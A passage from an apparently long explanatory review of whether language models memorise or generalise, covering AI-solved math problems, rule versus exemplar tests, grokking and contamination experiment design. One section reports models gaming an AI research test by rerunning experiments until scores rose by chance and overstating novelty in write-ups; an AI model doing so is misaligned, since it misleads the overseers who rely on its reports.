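A date split rules out recall of the official solution, but a model may still recall the solution to an older, reworded version of the problem. Researchers can reduce this risk by searching for older versions of each problem before using it, although the search can miss some. Contest problems also reuse a fairly small set of tricks, so instance-based generalisation remains possible even when no single old problem matches.

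### Open problems that turned out to be solved

If nobody has solved a problem, no solution can be in the training data, but it is hard to be sure that nobody has solved it. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, pointed out that the model had found solutions in existing papers. The site had listed the problems as open because Bloom did not know of those papers.

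Finding a solution in an overlooked paper is useful, but it is retrieval. An obscure problem may be listed as "open" only because the person keeping the list hasn't seen a solution. The label is much more reliable for famous problems, because specialists would have noticed a published answer.

### Problems that AI solved in 2026

The unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, is so famous that we can rule out a memorised solution. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among $n$ points in a plane that can be exactly distance 1 apart. In a large square grid with spacing 1, each interior point has four neighbours at that distance, which gives about $2n$ pairs. Each point far enough from the edge also has 16 others at distance $\sqrt{65}$, because $65 = 1^2 + 8^2 = 4^2 + 7^2$, so shrinking the grid by a factor of $\sqrt{65}$ gives about $8n$ pairs at distance 1. By replacing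 65 with numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways as the grid grows, Erdős reached $n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $C$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing, for infinitely many $n$, arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, for a fixed $\delta > 0$. According to OpenAI (2026), the model was general-purpose, not built for mathematics or for this problem, and the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. Most specialists had believed the conjecture, so a model that repeated the literature would have given the wrong answer.

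The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps $F$ from $n$ complex variables to $n$ complex variables. If the determinant of the matrix of $F$'s derivatives is a non-zero constant, then $F$ has an inverse near every point. The conjecture was that $F$ then also has a single inverse defined everywhere. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in three variables. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

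Checking the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture takes little more than calculating the map's Jacobian determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place, so anyone who had published it earlier would have settled the conjecture at once. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that verification is extremely quick and that brute force was very unlikely to have found the map. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that a few days after the discovery, Claude still said nobody had found a counterexample.

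The largest set of results came on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. For 42% of the problems, a complete proof was checked with the proof checker Lean. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples. The rest were general proofs, which a model can't find just by testing candidate objects one by one.

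The critic Gary Marcus objects that OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about the model's training. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), he suggests that the results could come from clever use of Lean and synthetic data, with no generality outside mathematics. That is a fair point about generality, but the model could not have recalled human solutions to the famous problems, because none existed. OpenAI might have trained the model on earlier models' attempts at the same problems, but some model would still have had to find each solution first.

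### Known techniques in new combinations

A model without a stored solution could still have assembled much of each proof from stored parts. Most of the parts of the unit distance proof were old. Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a + bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i^2 = -1$. The new proof replaces them with more complicated number systems that contain many more differences of length 1. It uses Golod–Shafarevich theory, from the 1960s, to show that suitable systems exist. OpenAI says that number theorists knew these ideas well, but that their relevance to plane geometry came as a great surprise.

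In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, the nine mathematicians who checked and simplified the proof identify a novel step in it (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The argument lets the degree of the number system grow without limit, whereas the Gaussian integers have degree 2. The number theorist Arul Shankar credited the model with "original ingenious ideas". Bloom thought the mathematics showed that number theory is more useful for such problems than people had suspected.

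Accounts of the October results vary by problem. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had never before ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers with given factors, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

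The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture seems to depend less on familiar parts. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even finding a good approximate solution is intractable. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, told her husband Scott Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", not the "long code" or "short code" she would have expected. A code here is a redundant way of writing down a solution so that a few random checks reveal errors. Her comments are a first impression, because Aaronson (2026) published them in *The Mathocalypse* the day after the release, when hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that its ideas are new.

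These results are strong evidence against the view that models can only adapt the solution of a similar solved problem. In the unit distance proof, the most useful material came from a field that looked unrelated to the question, so a search for similar problems would probably not have found it. But the model could have recalled every theorem it used and many standard proof steps, as human mathematicians do. It still needed a way to choose and combine them, much as column addition requires a method for carrying as well as remembered digit sums.

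### A training method the models had not seen

Success on open problems in mathematics doesn't carry over to every kind of research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a way of training language models. The target to match was SDPO, a recent human invention from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns only whether an attempt succeeded. SDPO also uses feedback such as error messages, by training the model to predict what it would have written had it seen the feedback first.

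Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after adjusting for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got better scores by chance, and both overstated in their write-ups how new their methods were.

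Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably trained on the paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, and it searched the code it was given for the name "SDPO". Owen and Bye attribute its score mostly to memorisation. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short of the original result when the researchers gave it the paper.

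Comparing Sol with Astra resembles a date split, with a single problem and two models, one on each side of its publication. Astra is also a stronger model, so its higher score alone can't show that memory helped. The search for "SDPO" is much better evidence that it did. But the models that knew the idea could not fully match it, so part of the difficulty was carrying it out. The test covers one invention and depends on slow, noisy experiments, whereas a model can check each step of a proof as it goes. Models could therefore do poorly here and still excel in mathematics, and poor results here don't show that their other successes came from memory.

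### Why solving hard problems does not settle how models answer easy ones

A model may recall a stored answer even if it could work it out. Most adults could find 7 × 8 by adding sevens, but they remember that it is 56. Similarly, a model that proves new theorems might answer a GSM8K question from memory, because the question and its solution occur many times on the web. The conditions also differ, since the October results took an average of about three hours of computation each, according to Leech and colleagues, while a benchmark may allow only a short answer.

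The results are also a selected sample. OpenAI's model had about 4,000 problems to try and produced results on 372 of them, or about 9%. This is remarkable for research mathematics, but it only shows what the model can sometimes do with hard problems. It doesn't show how the model usually does on easy ones, or how smaller or older models would do.

Success on new problems limits how much a model needs memorised answers. Suppose a model solves 97% of the problems in an old test and 95% of those in a matched new one. If the tests are equally hard, having seen the old problems adds only about 2 points to its score. Yet the model could be recalling the answer to every old problem and working out an answer only when it has none stored. Removing the old problems from its training data would then barely change its score, even though it had been answering them from memory. To find out which process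 it uses on those problems, a researcher has to test how the model computes its answers.

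## Testing directly for a rule

If a model has learned a rule, its answers should match the rule's, and some part of its network should carry out the rule. Researchers compare the model's answers with those of two simple programs, one that applies explicit rules and one that only compares stored examples. They also examine and alter the network's internal computation to check whether part of it carries out the rule.

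### A rule model and an exemplar model

English turns many adjectives into nouns by adding *-ity* or *-ness*, as in "availability" and "selfishness". In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) used such words to test GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. They fitted a rule model and an exemplar model to adjectives and nouns from the Pile, then checked which better predicted GPT-J's choices for made-up adjectives.

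The rule model starts from pairs such as "sensitive" and "sensitivity" and merges what the pairs have in common into increasingly general rules, such as "after *-tive*, add *-ity*". It scores each rule by how often the rule holds among the words it matches, and lowers the score if few words match. For a new adjective, it applies the highest-scoring rule that fits.

The exemplar model forms no rules. It stores every word and adds up the similarity of the new word to the stored words of each kind. Nakisa and Hahn, in *Where Defaults Don't Help*, give its general form. Without an optional term for overall preferences, the probability that a new word $x$ belongs to category $J$ is

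$$P(J \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{j \in J} n_j\, e^{-d(x,j)/s}}{\sum_{K} \sum_{k \in K} n_k\, e^{-d(x,k)/s}}.$$

Here $d(x,j)$ is the distance in sound between $x$ and the stored word $j$, and $s$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The weight $n_j$ is 1 for every word in the "type" version of the model. In the "token" version, it is the number of times the word occurs in the training text. The formula is the kernel formula for instance-based generalisation with a frequency weight added.

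Suppose the new adjective is "pepulative" and the model has stored only four nouns. One comes from a close neighbour ($d/s = 1$), ends in *-ness* and occurs 1,500 times. The other three come from more distant neighbours ($d/s = 2$), end in *-ity* and occur 100 times each. In the type version, *-ness* scores $e^{-1} = 0.37$ and *-ity* scores $3e^{-2} = 0.41$, so *-ity* wins with 52% of the total score. In the token version, *-ness* scores 552 and *-ity* only 41, so *-ness* wins with 93% of the total.

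The same conflict appears in the real data for the test word "pepulative". Adjectives in *-lative* have 88 nouns in *-ity* and 27 in *-ness*, but one of the closest neighbours of "pepulative" is "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile, against 26 for "manipulativity". The rule model and the type version of the exemplar model predicted *-ity*, while the token version and GPT-J predicted *-ness*.

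### Why only variable words can tell them apart

Hofmann and colleagues made up 50 adjectives for each of four endings and checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns that could be formed from them occur in the Pile. The last four columns of the table show how often each model made the same choice as GPT-J, averaged over 12 prompts.

| Ending | Made-up example | Different nouns in the Pile (*-ity* / *-ness*) | Rule model, types (%) | Rule model, tokens (%) | Exemplar model, types (%) | Exemplar model, tokens (%) |
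|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | tegornable | 11,081 / 1,034 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| *-ish* | friquish | 0 / 1,502 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| *-ive* | cormasive | 4,508 / 2,438 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| *-ous* | momogorous | 1,372 / 2,450 | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

In the Pile, every noun formed from an adjective in *-ish* ends in *-ness*, so a rule and any comparison with similar words would both give *-ness* for "friquish". Earlier studies that treated correct verb agreement as evidence of rules have the same problem, because agreement is so regular that stored examples would produce it too. For *-ive* and *-ous*, the rule and exemplar models agreed on only 54% of the words, so GPT-J's choices can support one model over the other.

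The token version of the exemplar model matched GPT-J best on both variable endings, and Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J forms these nouns by analogy with stored words. But the exemplar model's lead over the best rule model was only about one word in 50 for *-ive*, which is not statistically significant, and two in 50 for *-ous*. The exemplar model also disagreed with GPT-J on about 30% of the words, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The study tested a single rule model with its default settings, and another might do better.

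The results for GPT-4 are less clear. Hofmann and colleagues found that the token version of the exemplar model matched GPT-4 on 80% of *-ous* words, and the token version of the rule model matched it on 76%. On *-ive* words, the figures were 50% and 48%, so neither model predicted GPT-4 better than chance. Both models had learned from the Pile, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data.

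There may be no good rule to learn for these words, so exemplar-like choices on them don't show that a model failed to learn one. When Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 native speakers about the same words, an exemplar model also best predicted the speakers' choices, though in its type version.

### Frequency effects

If a model applied only a rule, its confidence would be the same for rare and common words. Hofmann and colleagues took adjectives for which only the *-ity* noun or only the *-ness* noun occurs in the Pile, and measured GPT-J's confidence by how much more probable it made that noun than the other. In all ten classes of adjective they examined, including *-ish*, confidence was higher for nouns that occur more than 100 times than for nouns that occur at most 10 times. The relative increase was largest in the classes where *-ity* and *-ness* compete most.

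Hofmann and colleagues take this result as proof that GPT-J handles none of the classes by rule, which goes too far. The result shows that GPT-J stored information about individual nouns, but it could also have learned a rule. In the linguistic theories they argue against, the mind does not store words that a rule can produce. A transformer has no such restriction, since it trains on every word in its data, regular or not.

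A rule combined with memory would also explain why the effect varies. Suppose a rule adds 4 units of confidence for *-ish* words and 1 unit for *-ive* words, and familiarity adds 1 unit to both. Confidence then rises by 25% for familiar *-ish* words and by 100% for familiar *-ive* words, which is the pattern Hofmann and colleagues found.

Nakisa and Hahn compared pure memory with memory plus a default rule on German plurals. Their exemplar model, which used only memory, predicted the plural class of 75.0% of 4,325 new nouns. When they removed the nouns with plurals in *-s* from its memory and added *-s* as a default rule, accuracy was 74.6%. A model can therefore do well on new words without any rule, and in German this rule did not help.

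They then invented two languages to find out when a default rule would help. It helped when the exceptions formed tight clusters and the regular words were spread over the whole range of sounds. The benefit came from regular words at the edge of a cluster of exceptions. An exemplar model gets these words wrong because their neighbours are irregular, so they are the words to use in a test for a rule. For the same reason, Gray removed a pattern whose nearest neighbours all gave the wrong output.

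### The partial-exposure test

Another way to separate rules from similarity is to design a test item for which similarity gives no clear answer. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) introduced such a design. Suppose a learner sees that a red square is a "dax" and a blue square is a "wug", then has to name a blue circle. A rule based on colour gives "wug", and so does similarity, because the blue circle shares its colour with the blue square and shares nothing with the red one.

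The learner then sees a red circle, which is also called a "dax". This fits the rule that only colour matters, so a learner with that rule still calls the blue circle a "wug". A learner that compares examples is now equally likely to choose either name, because the blue circle resembles the red circle in shape as much as it resembles the blue square in colour. The design is called partial exposure because the learner has seen circles, but only red ones.

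Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, ran this test on small transformers, using lists of numbers instead of colours and shapes. When the networks learned the examples in training, storing them in their parameters, they always followed the rule. When the examples appeared only in the prompt, the networks chose the two labels equally often, as an exemplar model would.

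Pretrained language models behaved differently. Chan and colleagues gave them the examples in the prompt, using words for colours and shapes, with nonsense words as labels. A model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule, one with 7 billion did so less, and one with 1 billion behaved like an exemplar model. They suggest that language contains many simple rules and that large models learn to look for them. In support of this, a small transformer also followed rules in the prompt after training on sequences that required doing so.

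The memorisation hypothesis is about information from training, so the relevant result is the one for examples stored in the parameters, which counts against the hypothesis. However, Chan and colleagues obtained it only in small networks, because testing it in a language model would require control over the pretraining data. The rule was also very simple, as the network only had to ignore one of two features. A network could also pass by comparing inputs with stored examples using a learned measure of similarity that ignores shape, since it would treat a blue circle as identical to a blue square.

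Results from a single checkpoint, a version of a model saved during training, can be unrepresentative. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested many pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. One prompt shows three problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, then asks for 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but a model that continues the sequence would answer 4. On problems like this, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary tests were stable throughout.

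Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited capacity and that recent training data determine which one dominates. Their evidence is behavioural, so the mechanisms remain a hypothesis. But with swings this large, researchers should repeat a test for rules on several saved versions of a model.

### Learning curves that imitate abstraction

Some researchers look for evidence of rules in the order in which a model learns. Jian and Manning (2026) tracked GPT-2's next-word predictions during training for verbs such as "give" and "sell" and verbs such as "go" and "walk". Predictions for the two classes diverged about 50 training steps before predictions for verbs within the same class did. Jian and Manning concluded that the model learned abstract classes before individual verbs. A simple program that counted words in the same text showed the opposite order.

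Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, produced both orders with a learner that has no classes at all. It estimates the probability of word $t$ after verb $v$ only from what has followed that verb:

$$\hat{P}_v(t) = \frac{c_v(t) + k}{n + kV}.$$

Here $c_v(t)$ is how often $t$ has followed $v$, $n$ is the number of times $v$ has occurred, and $V$ is the vocabulary size, 1,000 words. The larger the constant $k$, the more slowly the learner moves away from treating all words as equally likely. After one observation, the learner gives the observed word a probability of 9% if $k = 0.01$, but only 0.2% if $k = 1$.

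With $k$ at 0.1 or below, individual verbs diverged first in about 98% to 99% of the simulations, as in the counting program. With $k = 1$, the classes diverged first in 70% and individual verbs in 17%. The order depends on $k$ because the two kinds of divergence have different criteria. Classes diverge when a verb's predictions are closer to those of its own class than to those of the other class, however small the distances. Individual verbs diverge when the average distance within a class exceeds a fixed value. A high $k$ shrinks all distances, so the average takes longer to exceed that value, but a verb's predictions can still be closer to those of its own class.

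Houghton and Kapatsinski claim only that GPT-2's learning curve can't rule out pure memorisation. An exemplar model is therefore a fair control only if researchers try it with a range of settings.

They also question whether the distinction makes sense for neural networks, because what a network learns about "give" includes what "give" has in common with "sell". If so, it may be impossible to say whether the network represents a class or a collection of verbs. Researchers could still measure how removing particular sentences from the training data changes the network's predictions for "give".

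### A rule inside a small network

Because an exemplar model can imitate many outward signs of a rule, some researchers examine the network itself. The most complete analysis concerns addition modulo 113, in which sums start again from 0 after 112. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The model soon got all the training pairs right but did poorly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues first reported this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022 and named it grokking.

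Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds two numbers $a$ and $b$:

1. It converts each number into a position on a circle. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It adds the two angles, which we can call $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with standard identities such as $\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$.
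3. For every possible answer $c$, it computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.
4. It adds up the results for several frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

For example, 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113. With $k = 1$, the angles for 100 and 50 are 318.6° and 159.3°. Their sum is 477.9°, or 117.9° after a full turn, which is the angle for 37. A single frequency barely separates 37 from its neighbours, since 37 scores 1 and 38 scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 38 scores about −2.

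The researchers tested this account by intervening on the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. They also replaced the network's final scores with the sum of cosines that the formula predicts, and the error on the test pairs fell. These results are strong evidence that the network adds in this way. The calculation is the same for every pair of numbers and doesn't use any stored answers.

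The network also memorised its training pairs early. The general procedure developed gradually alongside this memory, and test accuracy jumped only after weight decay had removed the memorised part. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the leftover memorisation had acted as noise on the general procedure. For a while the network contained much of the general procedure but failed most test items, so poor accuracy on new items doesn't prove that a model has learned no rule.

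*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats memorisation and the general procedure as two families of circuits, parts of the network that perform a particular computation. In *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, Kaarel and Dmitry discuss why training might favour the general circuit. It uses the same parameters for every example, whereas memorisation needs some for each example, so weight decay favours the general circuit. But Dmitry reports that networks in his experiments often generalised without weight decay, while Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without it or a similar constraint. Part of the disagreement is over the definition of grokking, because Dmitry includes any sudden generalisation, even if it comes before the network has memorised its training data.

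### Failing to find a rule

Networks also learn procedures other than sums of angles for this task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changes to the training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms. The choice of training pairs matters too. When Hu and colleagues removed a square of sums from the training data for modular addition, they found a hole that did not vanish under grokking.

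Researchers can also miss a rule by using the wrong mathematical tools. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use nearly all frequencies at once, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this pattern appeared because multiplication was analysed with a tool suited to addition. With a tool suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies stood out, and the networks were turning multiplication into addition.

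For example, modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: $2 = 3^2$, $6 = 3^3$ and $5 = 3^5$. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, and convert $3^5$ back to 5. This is correct because 12 is 5 modulo 7. A report that a network contains no rule is therefore only as reliable as the search for one, which is much harder in a large model.

### Arithmetic in pretrained models

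In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues looked for a general arithmetic procedure in several pretrained language models and did not find one. Instead, they found individual neurons that respond to simple patterns, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and make answers that fit the pattern more probable. Many patterns together are often enough to determine the answer, though one alone is not. The researchers called this combination a "bag of heuristics" and concluded that the models relied on neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums.

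Anthropic described something similar in 2025 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to work out its last digit, using the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95. Some of the last-digit components, which Anthropic calls features, were also active in quite different texts, such as a journal citation where the model had to work out the year. When the model was asked how it had added the numbers, its answer was the school method of carrying the 1, so a model's own explanation is not a reliable test for a rule.

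Both findings count against the idea that these models recall whole sums, because each component helps with many sums. Last-digit facts resemble the "unit rules" of Hu and colleagues, since 100 of them cover whole numbers of any length. Components that respond to a range of numbers are harder to classify. A component for all sums between 90 and 100 is a rough rule and one that responds only to 36 + 59 is a stored case, but there is no obvious boundary between them. A collection of such components may also fail on numbers larger than those in training, which would look like a failure to generalise even though the model had not memorised any sums.

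### What an intervention can show

A neuron that responds to a pattern may have no effect on the answer. Researchers test this by switching the neuron off or changing its activity and checking whether the answers change as predicted. Nikankin and colleagues found that accuracy on a problem fell more when they switched off neurons whose patterns matched that problem than when they switched off the same number of other important neurons.

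Such an intervention shows that a component contributes to an answer, but not whether the component holds a rule or a stored case, because removing either would spoil the answer. It is more informative to measure how many items the intervention affects. Switching off a stored case should affect only that item and perhaps close variants, whereas switching off part of a general procedure should affect every item that needs it.

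The same method could show whether a model recalls answers that it can also work out. A researcher would switch off the components that solve new problems, then test the model on new problems and on equally hard problems from the training data. If accuracy falls by the same amount on both, the model probably solves both in the same way. If accuracy stays high on the training problems, the model has another way to reach those answers, most likely memory.

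### Separating recall from reasoning

Several researchers have looked inside models for a more general signal of whether a model is recalling or reasoning. At each layer, a transformer represents its input as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Hong and colleagues reported in 2025 that a single direction in this space separates prompts that require reasoning from prompts that require memory. Another group used such a direction to guide reinforcement learning.

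Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, with 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions. He averaged the model's representations of each group and took the direction from one average to the other. A prompt's position along this direction identified its group with 99.75% accuracy.

However, a classifier using only the words in the prompts reached 96.0%, so the direction may largely reflect the difference in vocabulary between mathematics and trivia. In an earlier comparison, where Nabi had not matched the groups for length, prompt length alone gave about 96.5%.

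The direction also changed with training. When Nabi repeated the analysis on a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning, its internal representations still separated the two groups perfectly, but along a direction with an average cosine similarity of only 0.45 to the original. A detector built on the original model might therefore stop working after further training.

A more basic problem for the memorisation hypothesis is that the labels show what type of question was asked, not how the model answered it. A GSM8K problem counts as reasoning even if the model has stored its solution, and Nabi himself says that a model may answer a factual question partly by reasoning. A better test would give the same questions to two models, only one of which had trained on them, as in the Hubble experiments, so that the wording was identical in both groups. If a signal still separated recalled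 answers from the rest, researchers could suppress it and check whether the model lost only the answers it had stored.

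## Planning a complete test: a worked example

Few people can compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on a test set. The table lists the best tests, at four levels of access, of whether a language model's score on a set of short programming problems depends on near-duplicates in its training data.

| Access | Best tests | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Open data and a budget to retrain | Remove the duplicates, put some of them back, retrain each time | How many points of the score depend on duplicates, and in what way |
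| Open data only | Search for duplicates, then compare problems of equal difficulty with and without them | Whether duplicates go with higher accuracy, but not how much they cause |
| Open weights only | Truncated questions, altered questions, switching off parts of the network | Whether the model stored particular problems |
| Answers only | Altered questions, new problems matched to the old ones | Roughly how much better the model does on old problems than on new ones |

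The lower rows need some caution because completing a truncated question is not proof that the question itself was in the training data. In one experiment in *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on data they controlled, and it completed 74.4% of the passages word for word although it had never seen them in that exact form.

For models that only give answers, *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares each item's original wording with a paraphrase. This mainly detects memory of the published text.

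Researchers who can't afford pretraining can still remove examples from fine-tuning data. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) did this with models fine-tuned to use unfamiliar code libraries and found that the models' gains did not depend heavily on the training samples closest to the benchmark. This result does not cover abilities the models had before fine-tuning.

### Five versions of the training data

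Suppose a team has open data and enough money to retrain its model, which has 3 billion parameters and solves 60% of 800 short Python problems. The team, the model and all their results are invented.

The team divides the problems into a seen and an unseen half, then trains the model from scratch on five versions of the data:

- Original: the data as they were.
- Clean: the same data without any exact, near or semantic duplicates of the 800 problems. Ordinary code takes their place.
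- Exact copies: the clean data plus 150 copies of each problem in the seen half, with its solution.
- Semantic duplicates: the clean data plus the semantic duplicates of the seen half that the team had removed.
- Similar but different: the clean data plus the same amount of code that resembles the seen half but doesn't duplicate it.

By putting back the original duplicates instead of writing new ones, the team can measure how much those duplicates contributed to the existing score. The exact copies are a positive control. If the model did no better on problems it had seen 150 times, the study could not detect recall. A few copies might not be enough, since Bordt and Pawelczyk found that four copies of a test item raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point and 144 copies raised it by 19.

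Before training, the team writes down which result would count against each explanation:

- Verbatim recall: semantic duplicates alone bring the seen half back to about 60%.
- Instance-based generalisation: semantic duplicates help the unseen half as much as the seen half, including the unseen problems that are least like any seen one.
- Shallow generalisation: the unseen half doesn't improve, or the control benchmark improves just as much.
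- A procedure learned from other data: the clean model scores far below 60%.

### Choices to make before seeing the scores

The team also fixes its similarity measure and its definition of a duplicate in advance, because these choices can change the result. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* reports that StarCoderBase-15.5B solved 30.5% of HumanEval, but 22.6% without the problems that had a perfect match in the training data. It solved 15.2% without the problems with matches above 90 on the 100-point similarity scale, and 20.0% without those with matches above 80. A researcher who chose the threshold after seeing the results could pick the most convenient figure. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends committing in advance to such choices, including prompts, exclusion rules and statistical tests.

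The invented team uses a strict definition of a semantic duplicate, which excludes examples that only give a useful hint. It searches with embeddings and a language-model judge, and two programmers check 200 of the judge's decisions. Standard filters would not be enough, since all the ones Spiesberger and colleagues tried together removed only 0.57% of their MBPP duplicates.

*Excess Separability* (2026) proposes an independent measure of a problem's difficulty, which is the share of a panel of other models that solve it. Each model on the panel must either be older than the benchmark or have been trained on data known to be clean. The team uses such a panel to sort the problems by difficulty, then randomly assigns the problems at each level to the two halves. Problems that share text or a duplicate go in the same half.

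Without a random split, differences in difficulty can cause large errors. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of Hubble models to simulate contaminated tests with known clean scores. When the contaminated MMLU questions were hard, the uncorrected score was typically wrong by 29 points. Giving less weight to questions the model had probably memorised still left an error of 22 points, because this also removed hard questions from the test. Predicting each result from another model's confidence reduced the error to 10.5 points.

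They recommend "spiking", or planting some test items in the training data at known rates. A developer who can train only once could use these items to calibrate a detector of memorised text. In simulations that covered only exact copies, ten planted items were enough for a simple detector.

As a control, the team uses 500 Python problems from another source, none of which duplicates a problem in the main test. The clean model solves 54% of them. A noisy test can miss a real improvement, so the team will treat the control score as unchanged only if the 90% confidence interval for its change lies within 5 percentage points of zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that also fixes such limits in advance.

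### How many problems?

Suppose the team wants to be able to tell a score of 60% from one of 50%. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one, known as 80% power. If the two scores come from separate groups of problems, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5)}{0.1^2} \approx 385.$$

The normal distribution values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% level and 80% power, respectively. A common variant of the formula gives 388, so about 390 per group is a sensible target.

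Testing whether a gap differs between two benchmarks takes more problems. A researcher might ask whether the score gap between problems with and without duplicates is 10 points larger on one benchmark than on another. This involves four independent groups, and the uncertainty of all four scores adds up. With scores near 50% or 60%, the bracket in the formula roughly doubles, and each group needs about 770 problems, or nearly 3,100 in total.

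Pairing reduces these numbers. If both models answer the same problems, only those that one model solves and the other doesn't contribute to the difference in their scores. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows that power therefore rises with how often the two models agree. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the required number of problems as

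$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(0.24 + 0.25 - 2\rho\sqrt{0.24 \times 0.25}\right)}{0.1^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results across problems. With $\rho = 0.5$, about 190 problems are enough, compared with 770 in two separate groups. In 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the paired formula required a median of 2.15 times fewer problems than the unpaired formula required per group.

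The seen and unseen halves contain different problems, so the team can't pair problems across them. It can instead measure how each problem's result changes between the clean run and another run, then compare the average change in the two halves. If $\rho$ is again 0.5, detecting a 10-point difference between these averages takes about 385 problems in each half, and the invented benchmark has 400.

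Collecting more answers per problem also makes smaller differences detectable. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which a test of 198 questions could detect a difference of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Questions that come in families make differences harder to detect, because they provide less independent evidence. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled when the calculation allowed for this.

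### Why one training run is not enough

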